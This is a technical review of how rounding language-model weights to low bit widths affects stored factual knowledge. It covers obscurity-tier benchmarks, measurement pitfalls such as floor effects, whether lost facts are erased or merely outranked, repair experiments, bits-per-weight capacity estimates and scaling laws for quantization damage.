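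Versions with 5 bits or more scored the same as the original, and good 4-bit versions lost little. Scores dropped at 3 bits and fell more steeply at 2. Migdał concludes from a chart of the tier scores against file size that the most obscure facts are lost first.

He also measured each version's Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original, which is zero if the two models give every possible next token the same probability and grows as their predictions move apart. The divergence had a nearly linear relationship with the overall score (a correlation of −0.981), so versions whose predictions had changed more tended to score lower. Some of this correlation is expected, since reducing the bit width worsens both numbers. It also doesn't show which facts a version lost.

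### How the obscurity tiers work

The questions come from a benchmark intended to measure knowledge that a model has to store because it cannot work it out. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) sorted them into tiers using six models, ordered from one with half a billion weights up to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question went to the tier of the first model that could answer it, and tier 7 holds the questions none of them could answer. Li discarded the roughly 15% of questions that a smaller model got right and a larger one got wrong.

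A tier therefore measures the model size needed to know a fact, not how often the fact appears in training text, though the two are related. For 78 questions about places and institutions, Wikipedia page views correlated at 0.77 with the share of models that answered correctly.

But this way of sorting facts partly predetermines Migdał's result. The first four models on the ladder belong to the Qwen family, as does the one he tested. Tier 4 consists of facts that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights could not recall, so a 27-billion-weight Qwen model that recalls some of them probably only just does so. A Qwen model a quarter of that size can recall Tier 2 facts, so it would be surprising if rounding removed those first.

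Across 93 models with published weights, ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights, Li found that scores on the benchmark rose by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. Size alone accounted for 91% of the variation. At that rate, a model with a quarter of the weights would score about 9.6 points lower (15.9 × log₁₀ 4). Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4 saves about as much memory as using a quarter as many, but the good 4-bit versions of Qwen3.6 27B lost much less than 9.6 points. At 2 bits, however, Migdał found that quality fell faster than it would from switching to a smaller model.

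Li mainly wanted to estimate the size of models whose makers do not publish it, and criticism has focused on those estimates. Outside reviewers of the first version found that the code did not score the tiers as the paper described and that the estimates depended heavily on the penalty for wrong answers. Li has since dropped the penalty and now gives wide ranges, such as 1.5 to 15.1 trillion weights for GPT-5.5. He also removed 89 flawed questions, most of them about a person or place that shares its name with another.

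These problems matter less for Migdał's comparison, because all his versions come from one model and answered the same questions. A flawed question adds noise to every version's score but doesn't favour any of them. Refusals could distort the comparison more, because the benchmark counts them as wrong, as Stanford AIMS Lab's *IKP* notes. A version that became more cautious after rounding would therefore appear to have forgotten facts.

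The scores in the hardest tiers are less reliable, though. Li identifies nine of the 200 questions in tier 7 as much too easy for that tier. Those nine make up 4.5% of the tier, which is more than Qwen3.6 27B scored on it. Li also attributes some correct answers there to lucky guesses, which are plausible when the answer is a year. With only six correct answers in tier 6 and eight in tier 7, a drop of two or three could easily be noise. Any evidence that obscure facts are lost first therefore has to come from tiers 3 to 5, where the model had more correct answers to lose.

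### The floor effect

If a model correctly answers 3% of the questions in a tier before quantization, its score on that tier can fall by at most 3 points, however badly rounding damages the model. This floor effect makes rare facts look safer than they are whenever researchers measure losses in percentage points.

Suppose that rounding lowers a model's accuracy on rare facts from 8% to 6% and on common facts from 45% to 33%. The model has lost nearly the same share of each, 25% of the rare facts it knew and 27% of the common ones, although the drop in percentage points is six times as large for common facts (12 points versus 2).

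The floor effect can also explain why the losses on PopQA peaked in the middle. Leaving aside answers that become correct by chance, the points lost in a group equal the share of facts the model knew multiplied by the share of those that rounding removed. The share known rises with popularity, as *When Not to Trust Language Models* found for almost every type of relation. If the share removed falls with popularity, the loss can be largest for subjects of middling popularity. For example, a model might know 10% of the facts about obscure subjects, 45% of those about middling ones and 80% of those about famous ones. If rounding removes 40%, 27% and 5% of these known facts, accuracy drops by about 4, 12 and 4 points. The model loses the largest share of its known facts about obscure subjects, but the chart would look much like the one for Mistral-12B.

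This does not prove that rare facts were more likely to be lost in Mistral-12B. The chart could look the same if obscure and moderately well-known facts were equally likely to be lost and only famous ones were safe. To tell these cases apart, Chang and colleagues needed to compare only questions that the model answered correctly before quantization, but they did not.

Their web-text result has a similar weakness, but the floor is less strict because a model's predictions can always get worse. An average of 4 means the model gave a typical token a probability of about 2%, compared with 37% for an average of 1. A model that averages 4 on a document probably never learned much of its content. The document may also contain no rare facts, since a list of serial numbers would score just as badly.

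The floor also applies to what a model can recall, which may be less than what it has stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) reports that large models store rare facts at rates close to those of popular ones but recall them less reliably. If a model already fails to recall a fact at full precision, quantization could damage the stored fact without changing the score.

### Counting only facts the model knew

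A better measure starts with the questions that the model answered correctly at full precision and counts how many it then gets wrong:

conditional loss = (answers that were right and became wrong) / (answers that were right)

Researchers need the individual answers for this, because accuracy before and after rounding is not enough. Some wrong answers become right, and these gains hide part of the loss. *HiFA4* (2026), on 4-bit arithmetic for a particular type of chip, gives the relation as

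change in accuracy = (helps − hurts) / *N*

where hurts are right answers that became wrong, helps are wrong answers that became right, and *N* is the number of questions.

Gains distort the results most for rare facts, because there are so many wrong answers that could become right. In the example above, the model answered 80 of 1,000 rare questions correctly before rounding and 60 after. If 10 wrong answers became right by luck, the model must have lost 30 of its 80 facts, or 37.5%, rather than the 25% implied by the net drop. At the same rate, about 6 of 550 wrong answers to common questions would become right, and the loss of common facts would be 28%. With gains counted, rare facts look clearly more fragile, though both accuracy figures are unchanged.

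Gains are especially common in multiple-choice tests. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) found that compressed models often had almost the same accuracy as the originals even when more than 5% of their answers had switched between right and wrong. For example, 4-bit rounding with BitsAndBytes changed 12.8% of Llama2-7B's correct answers on MMLU and 19.9% of its incorrect ones.

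The incorrect answers changed more often because the model's first choice had a smaller lead over its second. In Llama2-7B, that lead averaged 0.72 in probability when the answer was correct but only 0.49 when it was incorrect, so a smaller error could reverse the order. With four options, an incorrect answer that changes has about a one in three chance of becoming correct. On TriviaQA, where the model must supply the answer itself, Dutta and colleagues found that only 2% to 4% of answers switched between correct and incorrect. They tested only large models on it, and their measure combines switches in both directions, so it does not give the conditional loss.

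Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, come closest to measuring whether rare facts are lost first. They tested four models with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights on 2,000 trivia questions and called a fact widely known if the other three models could also answer the question. At their best 4-bit setting, the models lost 43% to 51% of the correct answers that no other model had given. Three of them lost only 6% to 9% of the answers that all the others had also given. The fourth, Qwen3-1.7B, lost 19% of those shared answers and 43% of the answers only it had given, although the 43% is based on just 18 questions.

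Each model lost between 139 and 164 correct answers and gained between 44 and 58. For Llama-3.2-3B, which started with 777 correct answers, a loss in that range is 18% to 21% of them. Its total fell by only 92, or 12%, because the gains offset some of the losses, so the change in the total understates the loss by at least a third.

The conditional measure has its own bias, because some answers that were right at full precision were lucky guesses, and almost any disturbance will turn a lucky guess into a wrong answer. If guesses make up more of the correct answers on rare facts, those facts will look more fragile than they are. Sathyanarayanan and Xu reduced this problem by comparing questions on which the model's confidence had been similar. The model still lost 38% to 56% of the answers that no other model got right, against 9% to 12% of those that every model got right. Lucky guesses therefore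 seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

A more serious limitation is that Sathyanarayanan and Xu mainly rounded activations, the intermediate values that pass between a model's layers, and kept the weights at full precision. When they also rounded the weights to 4 bits with GPTQ, their overall conclusions held. Random noise of similar size removed the same sort of facts, which suggests that poorly known facts are vulnerable to disturbance in general. If so, rounding the weights should put them at risk too.

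### Rare subjects and rare answers

Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, tested this by damaging the weights of eight models. The models had 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, and the seven kinds of damage included pruning, random noise and GPTQ at 4 bits and below. For each model, they kept only the questions it had answered correctly when intact, and counted how often the answers appeared in a public collection of training text. Under every kind of damage, the models tended to lose facts with rarer answers earlier.

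The rank correlation between an answer's frequency and how long the fact survived was weakest for GPTQ, at 0.23, compared with 0.36 and 0.37 for two pruning methods. A value of 1 would mean the two orderings matched perfectly. In a control task where the model only had to look up a code in the prompt, frequency made almost no difference.

The test on capital cities is directly relevant to PopQA, whose popularity figures would describe the country in this case, not the capital. Among countries that appeared about equally often in the text, the model kept the more frequently mentioned capitals longer. The country's frequency made little difference among capitals that appeared about equally often.

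In another recent study, Wu and colleagues found that compression preserved knowledge about obscure subjects. Wang and Bagci attribute this finding to the study's method, which grouped facts by subject and included facts that the models had never known. Both objections also apply to Chang and colleagues' PopQA result.

However, a model may still give a common answer even if it has lost the fact. When the damaged models got a capital wrong, they named a more common city than the correct one in 62% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A model that defaults to well-known cities will still get some well-known capitals right after it has lost those facts. The test also covered only capitals and school science, which are much better known than the rare facts people worry about losing, and most of the damage was more severe than a good 4-bit format causes.

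The most relevant evidence for phones comes from small models, and there is little of it. *Bits and Memories* (2026) reports that a model with 410 million weights lost nearly three-quarters of its ability to recite memorized passages when rounded to 4 bits. But reciting a passage is a much harsher test than recalling a name, because every token must be right. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026) examined definitions of rare words and found significant losses at 4 bits in five quantized models, all with 4 billion weights or fewer. At more aggressive settings, small models could still write rare words that they could no longer define. A small model may therefore lose rare knowledge at a bit width where Qwen3.6 27B loses almost none, and the loss may be hard to notice if the model still uses the right words.

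## Whether a lost fact is erased or only outranked

Suppose a full-precision model completes "Dante was born in" with "Florence" 40% of the time and "Rome" 35% of the time. After its weights are rounded, the probabilities are 36% and 38%, so its most likely answer is Rome. The fact has been outranked, because the correct answer is still likely but no longer comes first. The fact would be erased if no usable trace of it remained in the weights. A benchmark that scores only the top answer would mark both cases wrong, but the difference matters to anyone who wants to recover the fact or hopes it is gone.

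Sathyanarayanan and Xu describe the answers their models lost as knowledge removed, because losses far outnumbered gains, but outranking alone could produce the same imbalance. A right answer is lost if any one of thousands of tokens overtakes it, whereas a wrong answer becomes right only if one particular token rises to the top. Another result fits less well with the simplest kind of outranking, in which models lose their least confident answers first. Each additional model that knew a fact roughly halved the odds of losing it, and once they accounted for this, the model's own confidence in the answer hardly mattered. This doesn't settle whether the facts were erased or outranked, because they measured the probability of the right answer, not its lead over the runner-up.

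Experiments that look inside the model suggest that many facts lost at 4 bits are only outranked. At 2 bits, common PTQ methods damage the model so badly that it can hardly process a question, and its wrong answers are therefore poor evidence of which facts remain.

### How a transformer retrieves a fact

Current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B). For each token the model keeps a long list of numbers, the residual stream. Every layer adds to it twice, first from attention, which draws on earlier tokens, and then from the feed-forward part:

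new residual stream = old residual stream + attention output + feed-forward output

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's residual stream into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns those scores into probabilities.

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva et al., 2023) traced how two older models, with 1.5 and 6 billion weights, complete sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by" with "Apple". In the early layers, the feed-forward parts add information about the subject to the residual stream at the subject's last token. The relation, "is owned by", then reaches the final token. In the upper layers, attention uses the relation to pick out the matching attribute, Apple, from the subject's position. Blocking the final token's access to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right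 answer by up to 60%. Blocking its access to the relation in earlier layers lowered it by 35% to 45%.

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories (2020)* proposes an explanation of how the feed-forward parts could store such information. Each neuron has a key, which the layer compares with the residual stream, and a value, which it adds to the stream in proportion to how well the key matches. A key might match text about a certain company, and its value might then raise the scores of words that often follow such text. Llama, Qwen and similar models also have a gate for each neuron:

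activation = SiLU(W_gate · *x*) × (W_up · *x*), output = W_down · activation

The SiLU function leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero, so the sign of the gate's input largely determines whether the neuron is on or off.

Many neurons match a given input to some degree, so several candidate answers gain support at once. The right answer wins only if it has the highest final score, so a small error can put the runner-up ahead even when the right answer keeps nearly all its support.

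In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) found that early feed-forward layers contributed most to recall in GPT and Llama models, while early attention layers contributed most in Qwen models. The Qwen result is less secure, because one way of disabling the early attention layers hardly affected recall. Choe and colleagues think this happened because the method did not fully suppress attention, and a more drastic method supported their conclusion. Rounding may therefore interrupt recall at different points in different model families.

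### Where rounding errors build up

Let E be the rounding error in a layer's weights W, and let *d* be the error that the layer's input *x* has already picked up in earlier layers. The layer then computes

(W + E)(*x* + *d*) = W*x* + E*x* + W*d* + E*d*

W*x* is the correct output, E*x* is the error from the layer's own rounding, and W*d* is the error inherited from earlier layers. The last term, E*d*, is small when both E and *d* are small.

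In experiments by Chang and colleagues, most of the error in the later layers was passed on from earlier layers. They selected the tenth of their web documents on which rounding had raised the error most. Mistral-12B's perplexity on these documents was 5.60 at full precision and 8.67 at 3 bits. Returning the weights of the last seven layers to 16 bits lowered the 3-bit perplexity only to 8.05.

This was even clearer in the feed-forward gates. Llama3-8B's perplexity rose from 5.62 at full precision to 11.02 at 3 bits, and restoring the gate weights to 16 bits lowered it only to 10.45. When Chang and colleagues instead left the gate weights rounded and gave the gates in the upper half of the model the inputs from the full-precision model, perplexity fell to 6.53, so the rounded gates worked well enough when their inputs were accurate.

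Normalization makes some inputs more vulnerable than others. Before each attention or feed-forward part, the model divides the residual stream by its typical size and multiplies each entry by a trained weight γ:

RMSNorm(*z*) = *z* / RMS(*z*) × γ

The root mean square (RMS) is the square root of the average squared entry. A few very large entries often dominate the residual stream, and γ tends to be small for the largest of them. For example, suppose one stream is (8, 1, 1, 1), another is (1, 1, 1, 1), and γ = (0.1, 1, 1, 1). The first is about four times as long as the second before normalization, but the second is almost four times as long afterwards, because the first is divided by a larger RMS and γ shrinks its one large entry. A longer input *x* increases the output error caused by rounding the weights, since that error is E*x*.

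Chang and colleagues found this reversal in the upper layers of all four models they studied. Documents with smaller residual streams at the last layer of the full-precision model had larger errors after rounding to 3 bits, with average correlations between −0.66 and −0.80 across models. This helps explain why different rounding methods failed on much the same documents. However, the study measured how well models predicted web text, so it is only an inference that facts become vulnerable in the same way.

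Wang and colleagues traced losses in factual recall to individual neurons. They measured a neuron's contribution by how much it raises the log-probability of the correct answer. They examined four relations on which accuracy had dropped, such as a person's mother. For these, they took the 300 feed-forward neurons that contributed most at full precision and counted how many still reached the same threshold after rounding to 4 or 8 bits. Fewer did, especially in the last layers. The total contribution per layer fell sharply in the final two layers of Qwen2.5-7B under every rounding method, while in Llama3-8B it fell in the middle-to-late layers and rose in the final ones.

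Wang and colleagues conclude that quantization degrades information stored in the last layers. The Llama3-8B result fits this conclusion poorly, and even the Qwen result doesn't establish it, because a neuron's contribution depends on its input as well as its weights. Damage in an early layer can therefore reduce the contribution of an intact late neuron. This tracing finds where support for the right answer weakens, which may be far from where the error began.

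### Failed answers at 4 bits

In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, a study separate from their work on scaling laws, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) isolated the questions that each of four models answered correctly at 16 bits but wrongly after rounding to 4. The models had 7 to 9 billion weights, which the team rounded with GPTQ in groups of 128. The questions covered 39 relations, such as place of birth and profession. Llama-3.1-8B lost 2,116 of 7,777 answers, or 27%. The other models lost about 12% each, including 497 of 4,055 for Qwen3-8B.

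These are conditional losses, but the test was strict because the answer had to be the next token. A 4-bit model that wrote "a" before naming a profession would fail without having lost the fact, so some failures may only be changes in wording.

Zhou and colleagues examined four relations more closely and found that the right answer in the 4-bit Llama model usually dropped a few places in the ranking and often stayed among the top five. They also used the logit lens, which converts the residual stream after each layer into token scores as if that layer were the last. On questions the model got wrong, the right answer still gained probability in the middle and late layers, though less than at full precision, and other tokens then overtook it. They call this kind of failure "signal degradation".

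They then used activation patching to copy the full-precision model's residual stream at the subject's last token into an early layer of the 4-bit model. This often restored the right answer, so the later 4-bit layers could still produce it from a good representation of the subject. This doesn't prove that the 4-bit model contained the whole fact, because the copied stream may have supplied some of the missing information.

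A high rank is also weaker evidence that a fact was retained than it seems. Two of the four relations have countries as answers, and a model that has lost the fact will still place the correct country in its top five fairly often by ranking well-known countries highly.

### Repairs with and without the original weights

Zhou and colleagues next tried to repair the 4-bit models without retraining them. To find where the damage began, they rounded the layers one after another, starting with the first. In Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, accuracy on the failed questions dropped sharply once the first few layers were rounded, while in Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B it declined steadily. This suggests that, in Llama at least, much of the weakening Wang and colleagues saw in later layers came from earlier ones.

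More than one type of weight was responsible. Rounding only the feed-forward weights of Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits broke 62% of the answers in question, and rounding only the attention weights broke 46%. Among the feed-forward weights, rounding W_down broke about half, while rounding W_gate and W_up together broke 29%.

Zhou and colleagues made the repair in two stages. First, they kept the most sensitive weights at higher precision. In Llama and Mistral these were the first two layers, which they kept at 8 bits, raising the average to 4.25 bits per weight. In Qwen and Gemma they chose weights throughout the model whose distributions had unusually heavy tails, which raised the average to 4.1 bits. Then they found the layer whose prediction was most confident and amplified its scores by a factor of 2 to 9, depending on the model, to keep later layers from outweighing the answer.

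| Model | Right at 16 bits | Of these, wrong at 4 bits | Recovered by higher precision | Recovered by both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7,777 | 2,116 | 68% | 75% |
| Mistral-7B | 4,294 | 507 | 67% | 81% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,055 | 497 | 40% | 80% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 6,375 | 774 | 34% | 64% |

The two stages support different conclusions about the 4-bit file. Someone who has only that file can't use higher precision to repair it, because the 8-bit codes can't be computed from the 4-bit ones and must come from the original weights. When higher precision in some layers recovers an answer, the layers still at 4 bits must have kept enough information to produce it from better input. But the weights stored at higher precision may have supplied information that the ordinary 4-bit file had lost.

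Amplification adds no information from the original model, so it can succeed only if the right answer already scores well in some layer. If amplification alone recovered an answer from an ordinary 4-bit file, that answer would have been outranked, not erased. But Zhou and colleagues report amplification only on top of the first stage, so the extra 7 to 40 percentage points come from models whose sensitive weights were already more precise. The share that amplification alone would recover from the ordinary file is unknown. It could be lower than those extra points, because the signal would be weaker, or higher, because amplification might also have recovered many of the answers that the first stage did.

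The recovery rates should also be compared with a baseline above zero. The set contains only questions that one particular GPTQ model got wrong, so a different set of rounding errors would make some of the answers right again. When Zhou and colleagues rounded Llama-3.1-8B to 4 bits with AWQ instead, it correctly answered 28% of these questions. Even the 3-bit AWQ model answered 18%. Four bits or fewer were therefore enough to keep those facts, and the GPTQ model lost them because of how it was rounded. The 68% that Llama regained with more precise early layers is still well above 28%, but part of it probably comes from changing the rounding errors. The table also leaves out any questions that the 4-bit model answered correctly but the repaired model may have gotten wrong.

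### Testing for a trace

To show that a fact is only outranked, a test should use the low-bit weights alone and should rule out answers that score well for any subject. One way is to compare the score of an answer for the right subject with its score for other subjects:

trace = ln *p*(answer given the subject and relation) − average of ln *p*(answer given other subjects and the same relation)

Suppose a 4-bit model gives "Florence" a probability of 8% as Dante's birthplace and typically 1% as the birthplace of other poets. The trace of the fact, measured as the natural log of the ratio of these probabilities, is ln 8, or about 2.1. If the model gives Florence 1% in both cases, its output shows no sign of the fact, even if Florence ranks high among the possible answers. The test should include only facts that the model recalled at 16 bits. A separate run on facts the model never knew would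 show how large a trace can come from clues such as an Italian-sounding name.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights? (2026)* reports a similar measurement for facts that a model forgot during further training. The researchers scored each fact's log-probability on a scale where 0 was its value before the model learned the fact and 1 was its value just afterwards. Facts that the model had learned from repeated statements, but could no longer use in any answer, still scored about 0.69. When the model failed, it mostly gave the newest fact it had learned. Further training causes different damage from rounding, but the result shows that a model can fail every question about a fact while keeping most of the gain in that fact's log-probability.

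*Inside-Out (2025)* reports strong signs that models hold more factual knowledge than they express. It describes a simple classifier that uses a model's internal state to predict whether a proposed answer to a question is correct. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers sampled from the model were wrong, so the researchers had to add the right answer themselves to see how the classifier scored it. A low-bit model might likewise keep a fact that never appears in its answers.

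*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* describes a test that needs no access to the weights. The researchers give the model the Wikipedia passage that leads up to a fact, without the answer, and count the fact as stored if the model can usually supply the answer. By this measure, the 1-billion-weight Gemma3 failed to store 85% of the facts tested, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-weight version. These models were unrounded, so when a small model answers wrongly at 4 bits, it often never stored the fact. Running the same test before and after rounding would separate those facts from the ones that rounding made harder to reach.

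None of these tests can prove that a fact is erased, because a more sensitive method might still find a trace that they all missed. But one positive result is enough to show that a fact has survived.

### Collapse at 2 bits

Zhou and colleagues found a different kind of failure at 2 bits with GPTQ. Accuracy fell to zero, and the rank of the right answer fell into the thousands. They call this almost random guessing, but random guessing would give an average rank near 64,000, because Llama-3.1-8B has about 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. The better rank does not necessarily mean that any facts survived, because a model that only gave common words higher probability would also rank a country's name well above average. The 2-bit models mostly produced words such as "the", and the logit lens showed no sign of the right answer in any layer.

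At the subject's last token, more than 30% of the inputs to the feed-forward gates had the wrong sign, compared with about 50% if signs were chosen at random. With 2-bit AWQ, the share reached nearly 80% in the middle layers. Of the 1% of neurons that responded most strongly in the 2-bit GPTQ model, fewer than one in five were also in the top 1% at full precision. The feed-forward output had almost nothing in common with the original, while in the 4-bit model it was still broadly similar, even on questions the model got wrong.

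The repairs that worked at 4 bits failed at 2 bits. Copying full-precision activations into the subject's position had no effect, because the later layers could not use them. Protecting sensitive weights also failed, as did EoRA, which adds a low-rank correction without further training. When Zhou and colleagues kept the early layers at 4 or 8 bits and rounded the rest to 2, the signal stayed close to the original until it entered the first 2-bit layer, where it degraded sharply. They call this computation collapse.

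A collapse of this kind is poor evidence that the facts are gone. Zhou and colleagues also rounded only the first two layers of Llama-3.1-8B to 2 bits and left the other 30 at full precision. Accuracy on questions the 4-bit model had answered correctly fell from 100% to 42%, and with the first six layers at 2 bits it fell to 2.5%. The model could no longer retrieve what the untouched layers still stored. The fully rounded 2-bit model also scored 24% on MMLU, about the level of guessing, and 1% on GSM8K. It had lost nearly every measurable ability, so its failure to recall facts doesn't show that rounding damaged facts in particular.

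The collapse also depends on how the weights are stored, not just on the number of bits. In *Beyond 4 bits*, Sukthanker, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) compared ways of storing the same Llama-3.1-8B at about 2 bits per weight. With the best of the ordinary PTQ methods they tried, which round each weight separately, the model averaged 29% on seven language and knowledge tests, the level of guessing. With a vector method, which encodes several weights together, it averaged 65%, against 73% at full precision. One such method stores each block of eight weights as one of 65,536 patterns, which takes 16 bits, or 2 bits per weight. The patterns can match the combinations of weights that occur in the model. The vector model used about 2.3 bits per weight against 2.1, a difference too small to explain the 36-point gap.

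Training also helps. The same model reached 62% when Sukthanker and colleagues trained it with separately rounded 2-bit weights, and *ParetoQ (2025)* reports that suitably trained 2-bit models can match 3-bit models and often surpass 4-bit ones. Because training lets the rounded layers adjust to one another, the collapse that Zhou and colleagues found doesn't show that a model trained for 2 bits has lost its facts. High scores on these tests don't show that it has kept them either, because most of the seven tests are multiple choice.

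Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Linger and Lose*, measured stored facts more directly, though only in tiny models. They trained models with up to 50 million weights on invented biographies and used the models' predictions to calculate how many bits of biographical fact each weight held. A full-precision model labelled as having 25 million weights held 1.72 bits per weight. It held 0.14 after GPTQ rounded its weights to 4 bits, and no measurable amount after rounding to 3 bits. A model of the same design trained with 3-bit weights from the start held 0.55.

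A measured zero does not prove erasure, because the formula adds up gains and losses across all of a person's attributes and counts a negative total as zero. Very bad predictions of one attribute can therefore hide good predictions of the others. Paudel and Sheshappanavar saw this in models trained with three allowed values per weight, which lost most of their measured capacity late in training. In the 11 collapsed models they examined token by token, the whole increase in error came from the month of birth, which the models had never learned to predict. The models predicted names, birth years and most other attributes as well as they had before the collapse.

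## How many facts a weight can hold, and why small, heavily trained models lose more

Paudel and Sheshappanavar measure stored facts in bits per weight, following Allen-Zhu and Li's *Physics of Language Models* (2024). If a trained weight holds only about 2 bits of fact, most of its 16 bits are spare, which may explain why a 4-bit model can keep most of its facts. A small model trained on a lot of text should have more facts packed into each weight, and so fewer spare bits to lose. Experiments broadly agree, but most of them measure how well models predict text, not how many facts they recall, and the effect of long training is disputed.

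### Counting facts in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people. They drew each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and gender at random from lists of known length, so they knew exactly how much information the biographies contained. It came to 47.6 bits per person, not counting the name. A city chosen from 200 is worth log₂ 200 = 7.6 bits. If a model gives the right city a probability of 1/2, it is still 1 bit short and has stored 6.6. For a model with *P* weights and *N* people,

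capacity = *N* × [(log₂ *N*₀ − name loss) + (log₂ *S*₀ − attribute loss)] / *P*

*N*₀ is the number of possible names, 160 million, and *S*₀ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. Each loss is the average of −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct name or attributes. The losses exclude the wording around the facts.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, capacity peaked at about 2 bits per weight in models with 1 million to 500 million weights, whatever their depth or width. No model exceeded 2.3 bits per weight. The models could also use most of these facts. After further training on questions about half of the people the facts described, they could answer questions about the other half.

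Rounding the finished models to 8 bits with GPTQ made almost no difference, even for models already at capacity. Rounding them to 4 bits cut peak capacity by about 65%, to 0.7 bits of knowledge per weight.

At full precision, models stored about 1 bit of knowledge per weight when each fact appeared only 100 times in training. Every fact in that experiment was equally rare, though Allen-Zhu and Li treat the result as the figure for rare knowledge. In another of their experiments, which is closer to web text, only an eighth of the training text described the people of interest, whose facts still appeared 100 times each. The rest described people drawn from a pool of 100 million others, most of whom never appeared. Capacity for facts about the people of interest fell by a factor of 20. It did not fall when the rest of the text instead repeated the same 1,000 people. A model trained on pages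 full of one-off details may therefore never learn many of the rarer facts.

### Other estimates of capacity

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found a higher figure, about 3.5 bits per weight for models trained at 16 bits. They trained small models on sequences of random tokens and calculated how much shorter a compressed copy of each sequence became with the model's help. Random sequences have no grammar or patterns to learn, so any reduction in length must come from memorization.

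The two figures measure different things. Morris and colleagues count everything the model memorizes, and their model only has to continue a sequence it has seen. The biography models also had to learn the sentences and connect each name with its attributes, and Allen-Zhu and Li's formula doesn't count that learning. Other experiments give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied the random-data method to a different task and got about 0.78 bits per weight. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) reports 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trained weight for low-rank adapters.

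### Why most of the discarded bits carry no facts

Going from 16 bits to 4 removes 75% of the storage, but Llama3-8B lost only about 7% of its correct answers after 4-bit rounding in Wang and colleagues' test. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a weight holds at most 2 bits of facts, so at least 14 of the 16 bits hold none, and a 4-bit weight still has twice the room it needs. Morris and colleagues' estimate is 3.5 bits, which nearly fills a 4-bit weight. They also found that models trained at 32 bits held only 3.83 bits per weight, so doubling the storage from 16 bits added just 9%.

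A quantized model can lose facts even when its weights have enough capacity to store them, because training at 16 bits does not prevent facts from being stored in small differences between weight values, which rounding removes. This is probably why Allen-Zhu and Li's models fell from 2 bits of knowledge per weight to 0.7 when quantized to 4 bits, even though a 4-bit weight has room for 2 bits of knowledge.

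How much a model loses may also depend on how full it is. The 0.14 bits per weight that Paudel and Sheshappanavar measured after 4-bit GPTQ came from a model given more facts than it could store. The 0.7 figure is a peak across models of many sizes, some of which could have stored more. Real models have probably learned fewer facts per weight than either set of synthetic ones, which would help explain why they lose a much smaller share.

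Bits and correct answers are also different units. If the probability a model gives to a person's correct birth city falls from 1 to 1/2, the model loses 1 bit of the fact but may still answer correctly.

### Longer training and smaller models

The largest study of when models run out of spare capacity is *Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (Ouyang, Ge and colleagues, 2025). Ouyang and colleagues took 20 published checkpoints, which are copies saved at intervals during training, from each of six open Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion weights. They rounded the weights to 2, 3 and 4 bits with GPTQ and measured the loss (the logarithm of perplexity) on 1,000 web texts. Including tests of other quantization methods and model families, they examined more than 1,500 quantized checkpoints.

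Damage grew with the number of training tokens and shrank with model size. This formula fitted the GPTQ results:

added loss = 0.017 × *D*^0.5251 / (*N*^0.2261 × *B*^5.4967)

Here *D* is the number of training tokens, *N* the number of weights and *B* the bit width. The same trends held for AWQ and BitsAndBytes, with somewhat different constants.

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, reached a similar result by training their own models, with 30 to 220 million weights and up to 26 billion tokens. Their formula for rounding a finished model is

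added loss = *C* × (*D*^γ_D / *N*^γ_N) × *e*^(−*B*/γ)

with γ_D = 0.5068, γ_N = 0.3439 and γ = 0.5907. According to this formula, doubling the training text multiplies the damage by 1.42. Ouyang and colleagues' formula gives 1.44, a close match for two studies with different models and data. Doubling the number of weights reduces the damage by 21% in Kumar and colleagues' fit and 15% in Ouyang and colleagues'. Removing the fourth bit multiplies it by about 5 in both.

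More training also improves the full-precision model, so the rounded model usually improves too. But the full-precision gains shrink while the rounding damage keeps growing, and Kumar and colleagues found that extra training eventually made some of their rounded models worse. At 8 bits, reaching that point would take an unrealistic amount of text. In models trained on well over 1,000 tokens per weight, they found that the effect starts to matter at around 5 bits and dominates below that.

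### A worked example

Suppose one model has 3 billion weights and trained on 10 trillion tokens, while another has 12 billion weights and trained on 1 trillion. For the smaller model at 4 bits, Ouyang and colleagues' formula gives

0.017 × (10¹³)^0.5251 / ((3 × 10⁹)^0.2261 × 4^5.4967) ≈ 0.40

| | 3 billion weights, 10 trillion tokens | 12 billion weights, 1 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens per weight | 3,333 | 83 |
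| Added loss at 4 bits | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| Typical fall in a token's probability | 33% | 8% |
| Added loss at 3 bits | 1.96 | 0.43 |
| Typical fall in a token's probability | 86% | 35% |

The smaller model suffers 4.6 times as much damage. Training on ten times as much text accounts for a factor of 3.4, and having a quarter as many weights accounts for a factor of 1.4. The ratio is 5.2 with Kumar and colleagues' exponents and 7.7 with a separate formula that Ouyang and colleagues fitted only to 4-bit GPTQ models.

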